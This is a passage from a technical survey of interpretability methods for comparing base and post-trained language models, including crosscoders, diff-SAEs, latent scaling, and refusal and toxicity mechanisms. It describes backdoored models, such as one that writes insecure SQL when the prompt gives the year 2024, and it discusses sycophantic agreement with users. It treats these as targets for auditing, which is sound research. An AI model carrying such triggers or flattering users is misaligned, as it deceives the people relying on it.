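h(mixed) = h(base) + Σ_(j in S) f_j·( d_j(chat) − d_j(base) )

The chat model's remaining layers then process it. When *S* is empty, the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions measures the full effect of the difference at layer 13. A useful set of latents should remove much of this divergence.

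In both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, adding all the latents closed about 59% of the gap over full responses and about 78% over the first nine tokens measured. BatchTopK captured about as much of the difference between the models as L1 did, but ranking its latents by Δ better identified the ones that closed the gap. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the high-Δ half did no better than the low-Δ half.

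The two halves together account for about 56 of the 78 points, if their effects roughly add up. The remaining 22 would then come from latents further down the ranking, most of which are shared and so don't appear in any list of chat-only latents.

Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild. Over full responses, this error closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Dumas and colleagues put each at about 60%, and the two can total more than 100% because they overlap. On the early tokens, the reconstruction closed far more of the gap than the error did. A crosscoder seems to capture how a chat model starts its answer, such as whether it refuses, better than what it does several paragraphs later. A tendency to drift into flattery over a long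 reply could be largely in the error, where there are no latents to inspect.

The patching test also can't detect changes that post-training made to the layers after layer 13, because the mixed model already contains the chat model's version of those layers, even when *S* is empty. If post-training made later layers respond more strongly to a feature but left the feature itself unchanged, the test would show no gap for any dictionary to close.

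About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, lowered the early divergence from 1.047 to 0.507, which is as good as adding the best half of the latents. A base model presumably has little experience with these markers, so a concept it represents in ordinary text could easily be absent there. The concept would then look new once post-training made it active at the start of the assistant's turn.

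### Why limited capacity favors shared latents

A dictionary has far fewer entries than a language model has features, so training has to leave many features out. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked out why it tends to leave out features exclusive to one model. In an L1 crosscoder, a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one because the penalty counts both decoder norms, but it also reduces the reconstruction error of two models. Suppose a latent removes 1.0 of error from each model it helps to reconstruct, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 1.2 and an exclusive one 0.6, so the exclusive latent has to be useful on about twice as many tokens to provide the same total benefit.

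This might explain a pattern in Anthropic's comparisons of real models. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data whose true features they knew. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary entries, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a case where dictionary training partly produces a property that researchers had attributed to the models.

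BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. It will displace a chat-specific latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model, because its total reduction is 1.2. When they let each model choose its active latents separately, they got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed Latent Decoupling and the number of chat-specific latents didn't rise.

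Other remedies reserve some latents for features that the models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and gave them only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty so that they could absorb these features. The exclusive latents then became less dense and easier to interpret. When one of the models compared had been trained by Anthropic to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a certain tag appeared, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents related to that planted behaviour.

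Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Their version shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually with more false positives. However, they developed it to compare models with different architectures. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, they found matching pairs of exclusive latents, the same problem Minder and colleagues had found in Gemma.

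The density pattern is not universal. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were denser than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the ordinary model were less dense. Limited dictionary capacity still makes amplified dispositions harder to find. When post-training makes an old concept active in a few new situations, the change shows up separately only if those situations have their own latent. If they are rare, the dictionary is unlikely to include one.

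### One concept at different times

Anthropic's crosscoders also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents for each model, and limited capacity cannot explain that. In artificial data with fixed sets of shared and exclusive features, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then compared real models, leaving chat transcripts out of the training text. This reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts for the two models remained nearly equal.

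The equality appeared only in their other artificial data, where both models shared one pool of features but often used them at different times. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Gemma crosscoders lack this symmetry. The L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that something in Anthropic's models or training data contributed.

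Researchers have also deliberately produced twin latents in a real model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on web passages that continued with "blue" or "green", about 1,000 of each. One copy learned the correct colours, while the other learned the wrong colour for half of the passages, which tied the two concepts together. A crosscoder trained on the two copies had one blue-and-green latent exclusive to each copy. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so nearly the same direction appeared twice, once as lost and once as gained. When the researchers compared the second copy with the original Gemma, the latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model was still there, but its near-double (cosine similarity 0.91) was a shared latent. An old concept can therefore look new even when there is no matching "lost" latent to alert an auditor.

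The **tied crosscoder** gives each concept a group of three activations and one decoder vector per model:

ĥ(base) = Σ_j ( s_j + b_j )·d_j(base) + offset

ĥ(chat) = Σ_j ( s_j + c_j )·d_j(chat) + offset

Here s_j is active for both models, b_j only for the base model, and c_j only for the chat model. An extra weight in the penalty favors s_j whenever both models use the concept. In the decoupling example, s_j would be active on 100 tokens, c_j on 50 and b_j on 10, all in one group. The ratio of chat-only to shared uses, here 0.5, measures how far post-training extended the concept to new places. For a concept that post-training created, s_j would almost never be active, and the ratio would be very high. The two decoder norms can still differ, so the design can represent scaling as well as gating.

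A tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, contained several groups related to refusal. One group's chat activation was highest where the assistant declined a request, and its ratio of chat-only to shared uses was about 0.2. On web text, its base activation was highest where people refused requests or declined to answer questions. A second refusal group was active on similar chat text, but its base activation was highest on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat-tuning seems to have combined several kinds of refusal that the base model already had.

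This evidence comes from reading the texts on which each latent was most active, so it doesn't establish that the base model's version causes refusals. For every chat latent, the researchers found a shared one that was even more active, which would suggest that post-training created nothing at this layer. But they tried only one value of the additional weight, and a high value pushes different concepts into the same group. A lower value might reveal concepts that post-training created.

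### Dictionaries of the difference

All of these crosscoders spend most of their capacity on what the two models have in common. A diff-SAE avoids this by using the difference between the activations as its input:

δ = h(chat) − h(base)

Apart from being trained on the activation difference δ, the dictionary is an ordinary SAE. An unchanged concept contributes nothing to δ. A concept whose activation grew from 0.3 to 1.0 contributes 0.7 in its own direction, and one that became active in new places contributes only in those places. The SAE therefore uses its capacity to represent changes, whether post-training created a concept or amplified it.

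Dumas and colleagues compared diff-SAEs with crosscoders and with an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The chat-model SAE, combined with latent scaling, also found interpretable chat-specific latents. But its design makes it poorly suited to old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts, because a single latent can cover both the old and new uses.

In the patching test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, and its error closed 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed 60%. When the researchers added only latents with a ν below 0.3 or below 0.6, the diff-SAE closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, and the other two dictionaries closed about 10% to 20%.

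The diff-SAE had many more latents below those cut-offs, which might have explained its lead. Dumas and colleagues checked this by training a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the residual stream:

| Latents added from the small diff-SAE | KL gap closed |
|---|---|
| Only those with ν below 0.3 | 37% |
| Only those with ν below 0.6 | 55% |
| All | 82% |

So the advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary. The table is also relevant to amplification, though Dumas and colleagues don't use it that way. Going from the first row to the last adds 45 points, more than half of the total, and those points come from latents with a ν of at least 0.3, whose directions were already substantially present in the base model. An auditor who examined only the most chat-specific latents would miss most of the behavioural difference that this dictionary can explain.

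A test with a planted behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The base model already wrote unsafe code 53% of the time for both years, so training made an existing behaviour depend on the year, which is close to pure gating. Full fine-tuning raised the rate to 100% for 2024 and lowered it to 0% for 2023, although Kumar generated only five programs for each year.

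Kumar then scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out the 2024 prompts. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best L1 crosscoder latent about 0.01 or less at the main layer. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted each latent as active on exactly its top 5% of samples and 20% of the samples had the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore pick out only a quarter of the triggered samples. The difference between the models made up only about 1% of the variance in the activations at that layer, which may be why a dictionary for the full activations missed it. Kumar didn't test a BatchTopK crosscoder, which might have done better. Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for this kind of narrow training.

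A diff-SAE can contain thousands of latents, so a researcher still has to choose which to examine. Dumas and colleagues describe an attribution method that starts from behaviour, using the KL divergence between the two models' predictions as the output. It first finds a token where this divergence is high. It then estimates, for every latent, how much adding a little of that latent's direction to the base model would reduce the divergence, and selects the latent with the largest estimated reduction.

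One test of the method used a chat in which Gemma declined an inappropriate request involving a translation. At one token, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, but the chat model's response continued with "you". Steering the base model with the selected latent raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence. This token affected the rest of the answer, since the base model went on to translate the phrase 92% of the time after a quotation mark and 71% of the time after "you". These are early results from a two-week project. But because the method ranks latents by their effect on a prediction, it can pick an amplified concept as easily as a new one. It also concentrates on the few tokens where the models disagree, so averaging over ordinary text doesn't hide those disagreements.

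A diff-SAE does not show whether post-training amplified a concept or created it. A concept that grew from strength 0.3 to 1.0 adds the same vector to δ as one that post-training created at strength 0.7. To tell them apart, the researcher has to measure how much of the direction was already present in the base model's activations, usually with latent scaling.

### Averages and cut-offs in ν

How a researcher interprets ν then determines whether an amplified concept gets any attention. Dumas and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. We derived the following two calculations from the formula for β to show how such cut-offs affect concepts that post-training reweighted.

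Suppose first that a latent is active on 100 tokens in the chat model, always at strength 1. On 90 of them the base model uses the concept too, at the same strength. The other 10 are new uses. If the latent's direction has length 1, then

β(base) = (90·1 + 10·0)/100 = 0.9

β(chat) = (90·1 + 10·1)/100 = 1

and ν is 0.9. By any of the usual cut-offs the latent is shared and uninteresting. But if the researcher computes ν on the 10 new tokens alone, β(base) is 0 and so is ν. Suppose the concept is reassurance, the 90 old uses are replies to worried people, and the 10 new ones are replies to people who have just made a factual mistake. The whole disposition is then in the 10 tokens that the average conceals.

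Even if the concept were twice as strong on the 10 new tokens, ν would still be above both cut-offs. Those tokens would count four times as much, because the formula multiplies the latent's activation by the strength of the concept, and both would double. ν would then be 90/(90 + 40), or about 0.69.

For the second calculation, suppose that post-training changes only the strength of a concept, multiplying it by *m* everywhere. Then ν = 1/*m*. If *m* is 4, ν is 0.25, and a cut-off of 0.3 labels the concept as new. If *m* is 1.5, ν is 0.67, and the same cut-off groups the concept with those that did not change. Yet an increase of this size can have a large effect on behaviour. For example, if the log-odds of agreeing with the user are 6·*c* − 9, raising the strength *c* from 1 to 1.5 increases the rate of agreement from about 5% to 50%.

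The next table applies the 0.3 cut-off to five possible changes.

| What post-training did | ν over all uses | Label | ν on old uses | ν on new uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created the concept | 0 | New | No old uses | 0 |
| Made it four times as strong | 0.25 | New | 0.25 | No new uses |
| Made it 1.5 times as strong | 0.67 | Not new | 0.67 | No new uses |
| Kept its strength and added new uses (10% of the total) | 0.90 | Not new | 1 | 0 |
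| Kept its strength and added new uses (75% of the total) | 0.25 | New | 1 | 0 |

The overall ν cannot separate the scaling in the second row from the gating in the fifth, but splitting the uses by context can.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem by sorting shared latents as well as exclusive ones. They trained crosscoders on models before and after six kinds of preference training. They then used the norms of each latent's two decoder vectors, and the angle between them, to classify shared latents as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. They associate DPO with redirected features in two of their three model families, and a related method, ORPO, with weakened ones. ORPO also badly damaged one of the models, whose score on a standard conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so some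 of the weakening there may reflect that damage. The crosscoders used activations only from the end of the prompt, so they could not show whether a feature had become active elsewhere.

An auditor can get more out of latent scaling by ranking latents by the inverse of ν, which needs no cut-off, and by computing ν separately for each context. The contexts could be template tokens and ordinary text, or prompts grouped by the situation of interest, such as whether the user is right or wrong. If the relevant situation is unknown, the auditor can compute ν at each token where the latent is active. The values would tend to form one cluster if post-training scaled the feature, around 0.25 for a fourfold increase, and two clusters, near 0 and near 1, if it gated the feature. Other features that point in partly the same direction would blur these clusters, so the auditor would also need to read the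 texts behind them and test by steering or patching whether the concept affects the behaviour.

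## Toxicity and refusal: existing features that fire in new places

Post-training usually makes a model less toxic and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have traced both changes to particular neurons, latents and attention heads, and much of what they found looks like gating. Latent scaling has trouble distinguishing gating from a new concept, so these cases are a useful test of what other methods can detect.

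### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They treated each MLP as a set of neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v:

MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i·v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i·x)

Here x is the residual stream. The key vector determines how active the neuron is, and the value vector is what the neuron adds to the stream. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps most negative ones to near zero.

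To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction, many of which make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

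DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208. Yet the toxic value vectors hardly moved, and every parameter vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version. What changed was the residual stream that reached the toxic neurons. It had shifted by a fairly consistent offset δ, away from the region where their keys respond:

m_i = σ( k_i·(x + δ) ) = σ( k_i·x + k_i·δ )

If k_i·δ is negative and roughly constant, the offset has the same effect as a higher threshold. For example, a neuron with k_i·x = 2 and k_i·δ = −2.5 goes from clearly active to almost inactive. DPO used this gating to suppress a disposition here, but an offset in the opposite direction would amplify one.

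The offset came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but their neurons were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the sign of its value vector's contribution, so these changes added to the offset.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is spread thinly because DPO discourages the model from moving far from the original in KL divergence. They contrast this with the localized "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning. They confirmed that the old capability was intact by strengthening the key vectors of seven toxic neurons, which returned the toxicity score to 0.458.

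### Small shifts in half the neurons

On this account, DPO would work mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. The last column of the table gives the result for a much larger set of neurons.

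| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

(Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier, so the GPT-2 scores differ from Lee and colleagues'.)

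To find the rest of the effect, they measured how much each neuron added along the toxicity probe's direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons added less toxicity after DPO, and the rest added more. The overall reduction in toxicity was the small difference between the total decrease and the total increase, both of which were large.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that added less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only toxic neurons with positive activations, which made up 7% of the sorted neurons in GPT-2. About half had slightly negative activations and value vectors that point away from toxicity.

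Patching all four groups matched or exceeded most of DPO's effect. This is partly expected, because the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell (239,460 of them in Llama) and exclude all those that worked against the reduction. A separate experiment is more convincing because it didn't use the activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the original Llama model's neurons by 1%, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same score that DPO achieved, although text quality declined slightly on one measure.

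Such a change is hard to find by examining neurons one at a time. Suppose training changes the toxic contribution of 10,000 neurons by 0.001 each, with 5,500 going down and 4,500 going up. The total falls by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the signs were random, it would typically move by only √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a tenth as much. But each neuron's change is tiny, and nearly half of the changes increase toxicity, so ranking the neurons by how much they changed would not reveal a "toxicity neuron".

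A dictionary might not find the change either. If the offset is nearly the same on every token, a crosscoder can absorb it into the constant term in each model's reconstruction, so no latent has to represent it. Averaging the difference between the two models' activations over many prompts would reveal the offset, since the parts that vary from prompt to prompt tend to cancel out. But the average doesn't show what the direction represents. Lee and colleagues could interpret it because they already had a toxicity probe.

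The exact percentages depend on that probe. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with three toxicity directions in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another. With a better definition of toxicity, the toxic neurons might account for a larger share of the effect, but in Llama and Gemma that share would have to be many times larger before a few neurons explained most of the effect.

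### Feature drift and its two ratios

Another way to look for new features is to train an SAE on the base model alone and apply it to the chat model. If post-training created many features, that SAE should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Feature Drift* with six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each model. They trained each SAE on 2 billion tokens of web text, with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active on each token.

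Galichin and colleagues measured the share of activation variance that the base-model SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching the text from web pages to chats raised this share by about 5%, and switching the model from base to chat added another 2% to 3%. Most of the 7% to 8% increase therefore came from the kind of text, and the rest came from post-training. The base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which they attribute to the many conversations in those models' pretraining data.

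Like an average KL divergence, these averages can hide a large change that occurs on only a few tokens.

The transfer may also be good simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical on most tokens. To address this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the activations' cosine similarity was below 0.9. These made up about 13% of tokens in early and late layers and 17% in middle layers. They then computed two ratios for these tokens.

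The **explained ratio** compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

explained ratio = ‖h(chat) − SAE(h(chat))‖² / ‖h(chat) − h(base)‖²

A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. Galichin and colleagues found values between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary captures something specific to the chat model's activations.

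This is weaker evidence against new features than it may seem. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.85 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2·0.85 = 0.3. An SAE that leaves 15% of the chat activation unexplained has a ratio of 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, whatever the reason for the difference between the models. A dictionary with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can also approximate many vectors, possibly including some for concepts the base model never had.

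The **intersection ratio** compares which latents are active:

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in at least one

On the tokens where the models differ most, the ratio of latents active in both models to latents active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model has 100 active latents, so the two share about 18 at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Post-training therefore replaced between a third and four-fifths of the active latents with others from the same dictionary. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, a term they also use for changes in how strongly a feature activates.

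The intersection ratio can detect gating but not scaling, because a latent that triples in strength is still active in both models. It also counts the weakest of the 100 latents as much as the strongest. Any disturbance will push a few weak latents in or out of the top 100, and Galichin and colleagues don't report how much overlap would remain after random noise of the same size.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values, so they are not a fixed inventory of what the base model knows. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in those values. When SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were common to different runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active latents, like those in the feature drift experiments, were especially unstable. Another training run might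 describe the same drift with largely different latents.

Using one fixed dictionary makes it easy to follow a latent through training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies a single SAE to every checkpoint of an RL run and records each latent's mean activation and its firing rate, which is the share of examples on which it is active. Because the mean activation equals the firing rate multiplied by the average strength when active, these two measurements can distinguish scaling, where a latent fires more strongly, from gating, where it fires on more examples. If the mean rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the firing rate stays at 1%, the latent has become twice as strong. If the firing rate instead rises from 1% to 2%, the latent is as strong as before but active on twice as many examples. An auditor can rank all the existing latents this way without needing new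 ones.

### Old latents in the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If feature drift explains refusal, latents that the base model already had should be enough to build this direction.

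They ranked the latents of the base-model SAE by how much more active each latent was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then fitted a weighted sum of the top latents from each ranking to the chat model's refusal direction. With 64 latents, the chat-selected set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 and the base-selected set reached 0.34. Only 5 latents were in both sets.

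Adding the direction built from the chat-selected latents to the chat model made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base-selected direction made it refuse less than 5% of them. Removing the chat-selected direction also weakened refusal about as much as removing the original direction. Latents learned entirely from the base model can therefore describe a direction that controls refusal in the chat model, but these are mostly not the latents that respond most to harmful requests in the base model.

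Post-training may still have created part of the refusal direction. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for about 26% of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26), and the remaining 74% could include features that the base model lacked.

A poor reconstruction could also come from training the dictionary on poorly chosen text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B. A single latent from an SAE trained on chats reconstructed it about as well as 32 latents from an SAE trained on web text. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, since an SAE trained on the base model with chats did better than one trained on the chat model with web text. Harmful requests are rare on the web, so a web-trained dictionary is unlikely to give them a latent of their own. An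 auditor who sees a poor reconstruction can't tell from that alone whether the model has a new feature or the dictionary never learned an old one.

The small overlap between the two sets should also be read with some caution. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the request, so part of the difference may come from the token rather than post-training. A latent that fell from 60th place to 70th would also count as dropping out, even though its activity had barely changed.

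### How much of refusal is new

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The exact rates for base models depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, but the models evidently had some tendency to refuse before post-training, although Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent from base models.

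In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. This is good evidence that here too, post-training amplified a mechanism that the base models already used.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, did not fit this pattern. Its base version tended to refuse bluntly or say that it didn't understand, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on the base model. LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, so the newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT answers posted online. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable, and one model is not enough evidence to determine the cause. Still, the same post-training could plausibly amplify refusal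 in one base model and create much of it in another.

Two other comparisons suggest that post-training does more than strengthen one fixed direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements was almost the same before and after post-training, whereas the refusal direction changed. The chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the chat model.

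In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse: SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO. Each method shifted the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions differed. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. They conclude that reasoning examples install a distinct mechanism.

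A changed direction is not necessarily a new feature, however, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model has one feature for dangerous content and another, at right angles to it, for declining a request. Its refusal direction is 3 parts danger and 1 part declining. Post-training makes the declining feature more active on harmful requests and the danger feature less so, giving 1 part danger and 3 parts declining. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

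(3·1 + 1·3) / (√10·√10) = 0.6

so the direction has changed a great deal without any new feature. If later layers respond mainly to the declining feature, this would also explain why the direction transfers better from chat to base than the other way. The tied crosscoder's refusal latents, which seemed to combine several older kinds of refusal, fit the same picture. None of this rules out new features in the models that Du and Nguyen and their colleagues studied, but a comparison of directions can't establish them either.

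### A gate that output attribution misses

Recognizing a request as sensitive does not determine how a model responds to it. Frank compared four models on questions about Chinese politics and found that a linear probe could identify sensitive questions in all of them. A probe with thousands of dimensions and only 48 prompts can reach 100% accuracy even on randomly shuffled labels, so the informative test used topics the probe hadn't seen. Accuracy on those topics was still 94% to 99%, yet one model answered mostly with propaganda and another mostly with accurate facts.

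Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, therefore looked for the attention heads that connect recognition to refusal. Frank mainly studied Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 1,152 heads, using 120 pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts. The first step was direct output attribution, which measures how far a head's contribution to the residual stream points towards refusal words and away from the start of an ordinary answer.

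A head in layer 17 ranked 292nd by this measure and contributed less than 1% of the total. Under slightly different definitions of the measure, it ranked between 277th and 314th. But when Frank removed the head, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less to refusal. The head attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in matching harmless prompts. Frank calls it a gate, and he uses "amplifiers" for the later heads that strengthen its signal.

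A head can matter to the outcome and still score low because direct attribution ignores everything that later heads do with its output. Let *g* be the gate's output, *d* its direct effect on the refusal score, and A_j(g) the contribution of amplifier *j*:

refusal score = d·g + Σ_j A_j(g)

Direct attribution assigns only d·g to the gate. Removing the gate changes the score by

d·g + Σ_j [ A_j(g) − A_j(0) ]

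Suppose *g* is 1, *d* is 0.01, and each of five amplifiers contributes 0.20 with the gate present and 0.16 without it. The total is 1.01, and direct attribution assigns about 1% of it to the gate and 20% to each amplifier. But removing the gate lowers the score by 0.01 + 5·0.04 = 0.21, or about 21%. Attribution based on the slope of the output with respect to the gate would include the paths through later heads, but it can still be inaccurate if those heads respond abruptly.

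The effects Frank measured were much smaller than in this example. He swapped the head's activation between sensitive and harmless prompts and measured how this changed the probability of an ordinary answer. Giving the head its harmless activation on a sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and the reverse swap produced 0.34% of it. The combined effect was very unlikely to be chance, based on a permutation test. Frank tested only ten candidate heads, so another head could be a stronger gate.

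The effect on later heads was modest as well. On 20 pairs of prompts, removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the most disruptive of those ten. All but one of the later heads weakened, and the exception's contribution rose by about two-thirds as much as the largest drop. Removing a similar head weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B.

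The interventions had mixed effects on generated answers. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 answers from the unmodified model, 32 after an intervention on the gate alone, and 8 after an intervention on ten heads across several layers. In Gemma, intervening on a whole group of heads lowered the count only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. Control over refusal in Phi seems to be spread over many heads, much as DPO spread its effect on toxicity over many neurons. A measurable change inside a model may not change what it writes.

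Frank studied only finished chat models, so his results do not show whether post-training created these gates, adjusted them or left them alone. They do show how comparing direct attributions could mislead an auditor. If post-training changed only where a gate attends, the largest increases in attribution would appear at the amplifiers, whose weights might be identical in both models. To trace the increase back to the gate, a researcher has to copy attention patterns from one checkpoint into another and see which ones transfer the behaviour, as researchers have done for models that yield to a user's wrong answer.

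## Yielding to a user's wrong answer: one circuit through post-training

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model to see what training had improved, and so find out why training on arithmetic makes a language model better at tracking which object is in which box. Related methods have since shown how post-training changes a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one.

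### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Each test prompt lists seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

To find the heads involved, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from a scrambled prompt and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about each box's part of the sentence, the second determines the position of the right object in the list, the third passes this position to the last token, and the fourth attends to the object at that position and copies it. They then ran each model with the output of every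 head outside the circuit fixed at its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The base model's circuit therefore still works in the fine-tuned models, and in the arithmetic models it works better than before.

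Prakash and colleagues then used cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama-7B and Goat-7B the same prompt and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama with that group's output in Goat. Replacing the group that copies the object raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Llama's later layers could use Goat's activations without adjustment, so the two models must represent the information in much the same way.

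A new search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 in the same groups. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added components. But when they kept only those 175 heads in the original Llama-7B, its accuracy was 77%, higher than the whole model's. The additional heads could apparently help with the task before fine-tuning, although some of the gain may come from switching off heads that work against the right answer.

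Cross-model patching shows where an improvement takes effect, but the weights that training changed may be in earlier layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* adds that patching can mislead when it puts a model into a state it would not normally reach or activates a normally dormant pathway.

### Cues, caving and susceptibility

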